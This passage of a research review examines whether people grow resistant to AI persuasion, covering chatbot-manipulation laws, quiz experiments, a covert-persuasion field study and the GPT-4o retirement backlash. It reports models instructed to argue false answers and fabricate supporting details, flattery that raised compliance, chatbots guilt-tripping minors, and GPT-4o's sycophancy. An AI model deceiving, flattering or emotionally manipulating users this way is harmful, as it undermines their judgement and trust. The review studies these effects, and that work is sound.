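The limits on manipulation address the problem more directly. From January 2027, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes a similar rule in Oregon against messages that simulate distress. In October 2026, New York's governor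 signed a law that restricts twelve kinds of chatbot feature for people under 18 and requires companies to treat every user as a child until they have established otherwise. Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) reports that the law's sponsor had described chatbots that simulate sadness to make young users feel guilty about leaving.

These rules fit emotional neglect almost exactly, and adults already resent that tactic. Washington's list does not mention curiosity hooks, which also tend not to anger users. The list only gives examples, so a court might still decide that a hook such as "one more thing" counts as a manipulative way to prolong an emotional relationship, or as a statement meant to discourage a break.

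Since July 2026, China has instead required providers of companion services to stop promptly when a user of any age asks to exit, and has barred them from obstructing the exit by continuing the interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Because the test is whether the service continues, a charming hook could break the rule as easily as a guilt trip, even if the user doesn't notice or mind. The rules mention on-screen controls, voice commands and keywords as ways of asking to exit, so a casual "I should get some sleep" may not count. The penalties are also light, with fines of roughly $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or refusal to correct them, and up to about $30,000 if someone's life or health is harmed.

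## Quiz advisers met again and again: does familiarity build resistance or wear it down?

In most experiments so far, people dealt with a robot or chatbot once, for a few minutes, but someone who uses an AI assistant at work may ask it for advice twenty times a day. Repeated contact could build resistance, because people would learn how the system argues and where it goes wrong. Or it could make the advice so familiar that they stop checking it. Researchers have rarely tested which happens. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies used one-off tasks, such as rating a single message, and it called for research on whether persuasion strengthens or fades with repetition.

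Two sets of experiments address this directly. In both, people discussed a series of quiz questions with the same adviser, who was sometimes wrong on purpose.

### Ten questions with Claude

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 Americans answered ten quiz questions, each with two possible answers. Some were general knowledge, such as whether Darwin sailed on the Beagle. Some paired the right answer with an invented one, such as Neil Armstrong and "Lassie Armstrong". Others were about the near future, such as whether petrol in California would be cheaper in two weeks. The most accurate quiz takers won a £10 bonus.

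A fifth of them took the quiz alone. The rest spent two or three minutes on each question chatting with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who could win the same bonus for being persuasive. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They did not see the correct answers until the quiz was over.

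Claude lied fluently. When assigned to argue that Darwin had not sailed on the Beagle, it named a different ship and added, "i remember studying this in my history of science class".

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. These figures overstate both persuaders' influence, since people would have given many of those answers anyway. A better comparison is with people who worked alone, who got 70% of the questions right. People given a false argument got 62% right if it came from a human and 55% if it came from Claude.

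Claude started the quiz about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders, but it lost about one point with each further question, while the humans did not decline. Most of Claude's decline came from its false advice, which became less persuasive by 1.58 points per question. Its true advice declined by 0.45 points per question, which could be due to chance. In a follow-up with 374 people and DeepSeek v3, the declines per question were 1.29 points for false advice and 0.43 for true advice.

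A safeguard should work like this, with people growing more resistant to bad advice but not much more resistant to good advice. In the flossing and lockdown studies, by contrast, forceful wording annoyed people even when the advice was sound. The evidence for this selectivity isn't conclusive, though, because Liu and colleagues tested whether Claude's slopes differed from the humans' but reported no test of whether Claude's slopes for false and true advice differed from each other.

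### When would the lines cross?

If Claude started 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and kept losing one point per question, its lead would have been about 4 points at question ten and would have disappeared by question 14, only about ten minutes after the quiz ended. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, so on that trend it drew level with the humans at about question ten. The DeepSeek comparison is less reliable because the humans came from the earlier experiment.

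Reducing Claude's persuasiveness to that of a human liar is a low standard for a safeguard. People would be safe from Claude's false arguments only once they made no more mistakes than people working alone, who got about 30% of the questions wrong. Claude's false arguments succeeded about 46% of the time on average. On the fitted line, that rate falls to about 39% by question ten and would reach 30% around question 15 or 16. So at the end of the quiz, people were still worse off with Claude's false advice than they would have been alone.

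Ten questions can't show that any of these crossings would happen, because a line that keeps falling and a curve that levels off after question ten could fit the same ten noisy points. The human persuaders may have lost no influence because they had little to begin with, and Claude's influence might likewise have levelled off once it was that small. The rate of decline also depended on a partner that argued for the wrong answer half the time. An assistant that misled people once a month would give them far less to learn from. Everything took place in one sitting of about half an hour, so it is unclear whether the suspicion would have lasted until the next morning.

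### What did people learn?

Liu and colleagues found that people complied less with Claude and DeepSeek after clearly seeing through a false argument, defined as remaining at least 80% confident in the right answer. Compliance with Claude was 60.5% after such an experience and 72.6% otherwise, while compliance with DeepSeek was 57.4% and 67.0%. With human persuaders there was almost no difference (59.1% and 60.0%).

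The same pattern did not appear with human persuaders, though it should have if people who see through one false argument know more and so see through the next one too. Timing is a more serious problem, because seeing through an argument necessarily came before the answers it was supposed to affect, and compliance with Claude was falling over the quiz anyway. Some of the 12-point gap is probably due to that general decline.

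People may also have come to recognise how Claude argued. In two of the published conversations, it dismissed the invented option in nearly the same words, saying that one "isnt even a real painting" and the other "isn't even a real place". Simple counts of repeated words did not explain the decline, since human persuaders began to repeat themselves faster than the models did. But when Liu and colleagues had a newer Claude model count repeated turns of phrase and rhetorical habits, the averages per conversation were 3.1 for humans, 5.3 for Claude and 5.7 for DeepSeek. Length may partly explain the difference, since Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14.

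Claude sounded just as sure of itself when it was right as when it was wrong, so its recognisable style was not a useful warning of a false argument. Words such as "absolutely" and "completely" accounted for part of its advantage over the humans. These words may have impressed people until Claude used them about something people knew to be false.

About 91% of the people who talked to Claude guessed afterwards that it was an AI. Half of those with a human partner wrongly guessed the same, and this group's compliance with false arguments did not decline significantly. So believing they were dealing with an AI does not seem to have been enough to make people more resistant. The comparison is small, and people gave their guesses only after the quiz.

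Claude may also have become worse at lying, because the whole conversation stayed in its memory and models can drift from their instructions as a conversation grows. Liu and colleagues don't report how often Claude gave up on its assigned answer. In the second set of experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), models assigned a false answer conceded in 1.9% of first conversations and 13.3% of fifth ones. Half of all the concessions concerned a single puzzle about sourdough, so this increase may not apply to Claude's quiz. But if something similar happened there, part of the apparent growth in resistance came from Claude becoming less persuasive.

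### An adviser with a record

Jones and colleagues varied their advisers' track records. People answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of these questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the person's answer, and the researchers recorded how often the person switched.

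In some versions, people learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in others only at the end. The table shows how often they switched on the last question.

| Experiment and adviser | Told the answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
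| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first experiment ended by asking each of 123 students a question they had been unsure about. Those who had just seen the adviser get four out of four wrong still followed its advice 61% of the time. Unsure people might have switched about 40% of the time by chance, so the adviser had some influence, but less than the 61% suggests. In a survey after the last question, the students rated the adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so they had noticed its poor record by then, although most of them had just followed its advice.

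In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference. Repeated contact alone also didn't make them more or less willing to follow its advice from one conversation to the next.

The third experiment was the strictest test. It randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, 67% gave in to the adviser that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% gave in to the adviser that had always been right and 48% to the one that had always been wrong. The difference between 38% and 48% is well within chance, so students without feedback probably couldn't tell the two advisers apart, rather than preferring the worse one.

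The 67% reflects misplaced trust, because on that last question every adviser argued for a false answer against a student who was right and, on average, 95% sure of it. Four honest answers, confirmed by the researchers, were enough for the adviser to talk two out of three people out of a correct answer. Feedback protected people from an adviser that had always lied, but it made them more vulnerable to one that told the truth until the last question.

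### Why feedback mattered in one quiz and not the other

Liu's quiz takers also got no feedback until the end, yet they grew more resistant. The questions may explain the difference. On 12 of the 54 in the main experiment, more than 90% of people working alone knew the answer. A partner that insists Lassie Armstrong was first on the moon is obviously wrong, so people could use their own knowledge to spot its errors without feedback.

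In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people got only about half of the initial questions right, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. They still resisted some false arguments. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, false arguments on the first four questions succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 81% for true ones. But the students who had resisted an adviser's false arguments didn't go on to distrust the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

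Liu's quiz was also twice as long, it paid for accuracy, and its instructions raised the possibility of an AI partner, all of which could also matter. But if knowledge explains the contrast, people will learn to resist an AI adviser mainly on subjects they already understand, where they need its advice least. Formal expertise may not help much, though. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting, while those who enjoy effortful thinking were modestly better.

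### Human advisers and flattery

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The analysis covered 263 people, all of whom got feedback. Across all five questions, they ended up with their adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a human. These figures include questions on which the adviser agreed with them from the start. On first questions where the two disagreed, the gap was wider (83% versus 50%).

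Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it if they see errors. A perfect record raised GPT-5's success only slightly, if at all, while a mixed one cut it to 55% on the last question. Human advisers' records hardly mattered. One likely reason is that many advisers couldn't explain the answers they were given, even the right ones, so being right earned them little credit. When arguing for a true answer, humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity".

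The researchers also had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations from all four experiments. Flattery had the most consistent link with success. When an AI adviser's first message flattered the person, the odds that the person would switch were about 2.5 times as high, even after allowing for how the person opened the conversation. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so advisers may have flattered people who were already inclined to switch. Flattery also can't have been essential, because GPT-5 flattered far less than GPT-4.5 and was still very persuasive.

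Flattery might work by preventing reactance, but there is little direct evidence for that. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either agreed with their views or kept presenting both sides, with or without praise. The agreeing chatbot provoked less reactance, measured through anger and critical thoughts (2.09 against 2.75 on seven-point items), but praise made no significant difference to reactance. Participants found the chatbot less authentic when it combined praise with agreement than when it combined praise with a balanced view. The chats took about six minutes, so they can't show how people would react to daily praise over a year.

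### Distrust more than reactance

Neither Liu's nor Jones's team measured perceived threat to freedom, and the results do not look much like reactance. Claude argued just as hard for true answers as for false ones, so if quiz takers had grown tired of being pushed, they should have started rejecting its true advice at a similar rate. There was room for this to show, because Claude's true arguments had raised accuracy by 12 points over working alone and its false ones had lowered it by 15.

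The results for the one-line hints support the same conclusion. These hints read only "The correct answer is", followed by an option, without any argument. With feedback, people still learned to ignore the bad ones, following 29% of them at first and 4% by the fourth question. They had learned that a signal was unreliable, which people can also learn about a broken petrol gauge without feeling that it threatens their freedom.

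People also showed little sign of seeing hostile intent behind the errors. In Jones's first experiment, they rated mistakes (5.7 out of 7) about as likely an explanation for the always-wrong adviser's answers as instructions to mislead (5.9), which was the true explanation. Someone who thinks an adviser is confused has little reason to feel that it is taking away a freedom.

There may also have been some reactance. Being lectured ten times in half an hour is irritating, and people who received feedback found the adviser that gave wrong answers less likeable as well as less reliable. But the best reading is that they learned to distrust a source or recognise a way of arguing, which is closer to persuasion knowledge than to reactance. Learned distrust has the advantage that it can be more selective than reactance, and softer wording would not necessarily remove it. But people need evidence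 to develop it, whereas they can resent an order the first time they hear it.

### Experience and algorithm aversion

Research on algorithm aversion has long linked people's reluctance to use algorithms with seeing them make errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists low tolerance for algorithms' mistakes among the likely causes, citing work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues. Jones's fourth experiment fits this pattern. Two errors in four questions badly hurt GPT-5's standing with participants but barely affected that of human advisers.

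GPT-5's errors removed most of its initial advantage over human advisers, but people didn't come to prefer the humans. Even with its mixed record, GPT-5 persuaded 55% of people on the last question, compared with 51% for human advisers with a perfect record, though a gap that small may be chance.

People don't seem to start out averse to algorithms. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people made choices about investing and dating. In the first, 211 people in Britain chose between a human expert and an algorithm to invest part of their income. The researchers varied the expected profit and whether the participant had the final say. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average was 3.75, not significantly different from the neutral midpoint of 4. Across the three experiments,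 both control and expected benefits affected people's choices. The investments were imaginary and the algorithm had no track record, so the results apply to first encounters and don't show how experience changes people's preferences.

Schaap and colleagues also review research in which people accepted algorithms more readily when they had some control over the decision or had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. A company could therefore reduce aversion by making its system more accurate, giving users real control, or hiding its errors. They also cite a finding that people who say they prefer human advice don't necessarily use it more, so surveys in which people say they are wary of AI are weak evidence that they will reject its advice.

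### Weeks with the same chatbot

A half-hour quiz is a poor model of using one assistant for months. The closest test of longer use is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid American voters to use it. During the first four weeks, when it wasn't trying to change their political views, their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

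For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end. The study included 3,160 people. The covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up over time.

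People mostly didn't hear the message, so the tiny effect doesn't necessarily show resistance. For four in ten, basic income never came up in any conversation, and when it did, the chatbot typically spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even so, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only about 0.07 among people who did get the covert arguments. On average, opinions moved slightly towards the chatbot's side, so there was no boomerang effect.

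Users of the covert version were a little more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and a little less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). But they trusted it as much as the other users did and sent about as many messages. Message counts are a weak test of whether they would have left, because users had to have at least ten conversations a week to be paid. Without the payment, annoyed users might have resisted effectively by switching to another chatbot.

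The open conversation is more worrying if we hope people will resist persuasion once they notice it. People's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them rose by 1.55 standard deviations, about twelve times as much as in the covert version, but the open conversation still changed far more minds.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a month-long study in which people's agreement with the AI, as coded from their conversations, rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while their independent thinking stayed at about 6% to 7%. The AI was helping them reject false claims, so the growing agreement may have been reasonable. But they gained no lasting skill at spotting misinformation themselves, which they would need if the AI began to mislead them.

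Persuasion can also fade over time without any resistance. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of a single conversation with an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 by a later survey, while the effect of one with a human persuader fell from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. This fading protects someone who talks to a persuasive AI once, but someone who consults the same assistant every day might hear the argument again before the effect of the last conversation has worn off.

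Long studies also lose participants. For *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for studying how opinions change over repeated conversations, Italian adults argued with a chatbot about the same topic in four weekly sessions. The chatbot had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in their arguments and "never allow the user to change the subject". Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions. Many probably dropped out for ordinary reasons, but anyone who couldn't stand being pressed this way would also have left. Analyses of those who stayed could therefore make people in general look more tolerant of pressure than they are. The same selection is more extreme among people who stay with one model for months because they have grown attached to it.

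### Which harmful requests come with feedback?

If resistance to AI advice depends on learning that the advice was bad, it will be strong for some kinds of harm and nearly absent for others. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life often comes late, as with financial or dietary advice, or is hard to interpret, as when a job application fails. Feedback on political, historical and personal matters may never come. The examples below apply this to requests an AI system might make.

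| Request | What the person finds out | Chance to learn distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Run this code, or take this exit | An error message or a wrong turn within minutes | Good |
| Pay this deposit today (to a fraudster) | The money is gone | Good, but too late for this payment |
| Move your savings into this fund | Returns over years, which also depend on the market | Poor |
| Leave this job off your CV | A rejection with many possible causes | Poor |
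| Book this hotel (which pays a commission) | The room is fine, and the cheaper one never appeared | Almost none |
| Share your contacts with this service | Usually nothing | Almost none |
| Stop speaking to your sister, or vote for this candidate | No agreed answer | Almost none |

The requests with quick, clear feedback are mostly ones where the AI system has failed at its task. Its maker has a strong incentive to fix those failures because users notice them and leave. Requests that benefit the maker but harm the user are more likely to be lower in the table, where users wouldn't see the harm even if nobody hid it.

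Accurate feedback on everyday tasks can also make the rare harmful request more dangerous. Suppose the woman with the dentist's appointment has used her calendar agent for a year and has confirmed hundreds of times that it moved a meeting as it said, compared with the four confirmations that preceded the false advice in Jones's third experiment. If the agent then tells her to switch to a dental plan that pays the agent's maker a commission, its record with her calendar may make her more likely to agree, although that record is no evidence that the plan is good.

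## The withdrawal of GPT-4o: when users defend the AI

Using the same AI system for months can build attachment as well as trust. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some people who had used the model for more than a year campaigned to get it back. Much of what they wrote looks like reactance, but they were angry at the company and wanted to keep the AI.

### Removed, restored, retired

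OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The release notes, quoted in Willison (2025), listed eight older models, including GPT-4o, that would retire at the launch. There was no transition period, and ChatGPT switched old conversations to GPT-5 when users opened them. GPT-5 also came with a router, which decides which of two models answers each query (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025). Users therefore lost a model they liked and some of their control over which model replaced it. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, blamed the router for the backlash.

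OpenAI gave way almost at once. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o and that the company would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer it, Willison reports. On 12 August he said the model was back for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*.

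On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now had the warmth and creativity GPT-4o's users had asked for. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* confirm that the removal went ahead as scheduled.

Some users were still campaigning in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The article describes how their demands shrank. The "weights" in the table are the numbers that make up a trained model.

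| When | What campaigners wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Bring GPT-4o back | OpenAI restored it within days |
| September 2025 | Stop passing sensitive chats to another model | OpenAI called this a safety measure and kept it |
| January 2026 | Cancel the retirement | A petition passed 20,000 signatures, but OpenAI went ahead |
| February 2026 | Release the weights for research | A new petition had 472 signatures by October |
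| July 2026 | Release the weights, or at least promise not to delete them | OpenAI had not responded by October |

The larger petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October, having gained fewer than 4,000 since passing 20,000. Two weeks after the retirement, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices.

It isn't clear how many people the loss affected. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% of them could be several hundred thousand people. The February petition disputed the 0.1% figure as a measure of demand, because ChatGPT put people on GPT-5 unless they switched back, and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o.

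### What the protesters wrote

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them. Two researchers read every post and applied ten codes, such as "companionship attribution" for treating the model as a companion.

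About 27% of the posts expressed what Lai calls relational attachment. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", meaning that their companion, Rui, could not exist on another model. About 13% expressed instrumental dependency, in which people had built the model into their work, and 6% expressed both. More than half of the posts received none of the ten codes.

The 13% probably overstates how many people were defending a work tool. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, received the code for productivity. The published counts add up only if most of the "instrumental" posts received a different code, for feeling valued and understood, which sounds more like attachment than dependence on software.

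Lai then tested whether losing a choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. A program used keywords to score each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice. Phrases such as "can't choose" scored 2, and coercive ones such as "forced" scored 3. The program also searched for the language of rights ("user control", "democracy") and of grief or betrayal ("friend", "soul").

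Rights language appeared in 52% of the posts that scored 3 and in about 15% of the rest. Grief and betrayal showed no such pattern. Lai calls this "consistent with a reactance-like mechanism", since people who feel forced would be expected to demand back the freedom they lost, which grief alone need not lead them to do.

The evidence for that is thin. Only 31 posts scored 3, so the 52% is 16 posts. The two word lists may also overlap, although Lai describes them as separate. The published examples include "removed without consent" as a sign of coercion and "consent" as a sign of rights language, so one phrase could count as both.

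A bigger problem is that the program missed many posts about lost choice. The two researchers had judged by hand whether each post described a loss of choice, and the accuracy figures in the paper imply that they found one in about 45% of posts. The program found one in fewer than 6%. It therefore put roughly 600 posts that the researchers thought were about lost choice in the group that supposedly didn't mention it. Lai describes the estimates as coarse lower bounds, but with errors this large, the true association could also be weaker than the reported one. Repeating the comparison with the researchers' judgements would be a better test.

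Still, the hand coding suggests that loss of choice was one of the most common complaints. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one user wrote, and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent taking away a child's plate. These users were writing for an audience and didn't complete a reactance scale, but their complaints are close to what Brehm describes as a threat to freedom.

### Defending access to the AI

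In the experiments with robots and chatbots, the AI threatened a freedom and the person resisted the AI. Here the company threatened users' freedom to access the AI. Brehm's theory covers both cases equally well, because it doesn't depend on what the freedom is for.

The theory also explains why users campaigned for GPT-4o in particular when OpenAI had removed eight models at once. A loss matters less when there is a close substitute, as with the toys in Brehm and Weinraub's experiment. Someone who used GPT-4o to tidy up spreadsheets could use GPT-5 instead, but it was no substitute for someone who thought of GPT-4o as Rui, especially after many months of conversation. Long familiarity with an AI can therefore increase reactance, though against whoever takes the AI away rather than against the AI itself.

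People who want a model back usually can't restore it themselves, because it runs on its maker's computers. Lai suggests that this explains why so few of the posts mention moving to a rival service. Users who think their companion exists only on one platform can't save it by leaving, so they can only pressure the company.

This kind of reactance can protect a harmful model instead of guarding against it. QbitAI notes that OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and went along with dangerous decisions, and that seven lawsuits in November alleged that the model manipulated people's emotions over long conversations. OpenAI did not give either as its reason for retiring GPT-4o. But if a company or a regulator had to withdraw a harmful model, its most attached users would probably be the first to object. The September petition already opposed what OpenAI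 described as a safety measure.

OpenAI says that feedback from the protest directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and let users adjust their warmth. Users had good reasons to want these changes, but their resistance to the company also produced assistants that are easier to like, and liking was associated with lower reactance in the robot experiments.

China had a similar case in July 2026, when at least two large platforms deleted the AI characters users had made, on the day new rules on companion services took effect. Among other things, the rules forbid services to encourage emotional dependence. 姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), describes users who complained together, sued the platforms, and insisted that they were defending their digital intellectual property and were not emotionally dependent. Rumours spread that the removal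 was temporary, and some people refused to move their data elsewhere. Others gave up. A woman who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong said that you can't exactly fight the platforms, and she didn't try to save her companion.

### Fighting what might change, accepting what won't

These two responses resemble the ones that *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) set out to explain. Research on reactance suggests that people value a freedom more when someone restricts it, while research on rationalisation suggests that people talk themselves into liking whatever they are stuck with. The paper proposes that how people respond depends on whether the restriction is absolute, meaning certain, complete and permanent.

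In their first experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. A second read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, and that they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they would support the lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

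Students for whom the law was certain were more favourable to lower limits than those who knew of no law, and students for whom it was probable were less favourable, though the second difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .06). Both differences were clear among students who drove often and absent among those who rarely did. The theory predicts this, since people have no need to fight or justify a rule that doesn't affect them.

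Another possible explanation was that a law simply sounds better when it is certain to pass. To test this, the second experiment had 258 Americans read about a ban, in either the United States or India, on using a phone while driving. If certainty only made the ban sound sensible, the country shouldn't matter. But people who read that the ban was certain in their own country said that using a phone at the wheel was less important to them than did people who read the same about India. When the ban was likely but not certain, those reading about their own country said that using a phone at the wheel was more important to them, even when officials had only a small chance of voting the ban down.

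The result is neat, but the groups were small, with about 25 people each in the first experiment and 32 in the second. Participants were also responding to a law they had just read about and did not have to obey.

No direct replication seems to have been published. *Turning Restriction Into Change* tested something similar with about 110 people, comparing a voluntary environmental scheme with two mandatory versions, one absolute and one not. It found that neither mandatory version raised reactance significantly, and its published figures conflict on which of the two raised it more. The study is too small to confirm or refute the theory.

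Field studies give some support to the half about rationalisation. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared attitudes just before and just after a change took effect. People in San Francisco were more positive about a ban on plastic water bottles the week after it began than the week before. After a law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers in Ontario remembered having smoked less in those places than they had reported earlier. *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Americans became more favourable to Donald Trump's presidency in the three days after his first inauguration, including people who had wanted someone else and people who thought he had performed badly that day.

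None of these studies varied whether a restriction could be avoided, so they don't test the contrast with reactance. They also cover only days or weeks. The amount of rationalisation also seems to depend on the issue. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

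Laurin and colleagues' account of rationalisation drew on cognitive dissonance research, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. A classic prediction is that people who freely agree to argue against their own view will move towards the view they argued for. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses an attempt by 39 laboratories to reproduce this effect with 4,898 people, which did not find it. That experiment was not about restrictions, but it is a reason to be careful with small studies of how people justify their circumstances.

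### Did GPT-4o's users come to accept the loss?

In August 2025 the removal was clearly reversible, since Altman was answering users' complaints within a day. The theory predicts strong reactance at that point, and users showed it. It also predicts that after February 2026 users would start to feel that GPT-4o had not been so special. The small vigil and the 472 signatures would fit this prediction, but people may also have got bored or found another model they liked. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have had to ask the same users, both before and after the removal, how much they valued GPT-4o.

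The continued campaigning doesn't refute the theory, because the campaigners may never have seen the loss as final. They had won once before, OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to software developers after removing it from ChatGPT, and the weights still existed. In China, the rumour that the removal was temporary could have prolonged resistance in the same way, although people who want to keep resisting are also more likely to believe such rumours.

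The restaurant owner fits less well. She treated the loss as final, but a month later she was still so distracted that she cut her hand without noticing, and at night she read old conversations until she fell asleep. She had stopped resisting, but she had not decided that the companion hadn't mattered. A company can't distinguish resignation from rationalisation by counting complaints, but a resigned person may start to object again if an alternative appears.

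Lai recommends that companies offer archives or continued access to old models. QbitAI reports that Anthropic has partly done this by promising to keep the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists. Such measures should reduce reactance by making the loss smaller, but they also make it less final, which on Laurin's account could keep people fighting for longer.

### When AI becomes unavoidable

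The same theory applies to AI systems that people didn't ask for. Suppose a bank replaces its telephone staff with an AI agent. During a trial, customers may think enough complaints will bring the staff back, so the theory predicts they will resist and value human staff more than before. Once the bank and its competitors have closed their phone lines for good, resistance achieves nothing. Customers should then start to say they never much needed to talk to a person, much as the Ontario smokers revised their memories. The change should come soon after the switch becomes final and be largest among people who used to phone most often.

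Customers might also come to accept the agent because it works well. To separate the two explanations, the bank could introduce the same agent in two regions, telling customers in one that the change is permanent and those in the other that it will decide after a year whether to keep it. The prediction fails if customers who were told the change is permanent are at least as opposed as the others. It would also be doubtful if opposition to AI in some service kept rising for years after people could no longer avoid it.

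Laurin and colleagues accept that some restrictions, however certain, may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise. This is reasonable, but unless researchers decide beforehand which uses of AI count as abhorrent, they can use this exception to explain away results that contradict the theory.

Gradual changes may meet little resistance even before they are final. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people responded favourably to a restrictive policy when nobody pointed out that it was restrictive. A bank that moves its phone number to a less visible page each year may never provoke the objections it would get if it announced that it was closing its phone line.

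People can accept that an agent is there to stay without doing what it asks. A customer who has stopped complaining about the bank's agent can still refuse a loan it offers, and the theory gives no reason to expect reactance to disappear when people can say no. It predicts the most acceptance where the agent's decisions are final, such as a rejected insurance claim with no appeal, which is where people would most need to object.

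### AI in general and one's own assistant

The GPT-4o campaign was a clear case of people becoming less resistant to an assistant they knew, but not to AI in general. The protesters' attachment to GPT-4o had made them less willing to accept another AI, and many were hostile to GPT-5. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", before comparing it to an unpleasant person.

*How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions* (Oh, Nah and Yang) reports a survey of 297 people about the AI applications they already used. Those who saw their applications as more autonomous felt a greater threat to their freedom and more reactance. They also found the applications better personalised, which cancelled out the effect of reactance on their attitudes. So people can feel that their AI threatens their freedom and still like it because it suits them.

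The survey also found that perceived autonomy went with a greater threat to freedom among people who felt they had more agency, or control of their own. This fits Brehm's view that people must believe they have a freedom before anyone can threaten it. If months of handing over decisions make users feel less in control, they may also become slower to notice a threat. The survey can't test that, because people answered it only once and it left out anyone who had disliked an application enough to stop using it.

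Opinion polls can mislead on this point too. When a poll asks people whether AI worries them, it measures their view of AI in general, including systems they have only read about. Their unease could rise every year while they become more attached to the assistant on their phone. Or it could fall because AI has become ordinary, even if they remain quick to refuse a pushy request. To show how one affects the other, a poll would have to ask the same people over time about both their general unease and how they respond to the AI they use.

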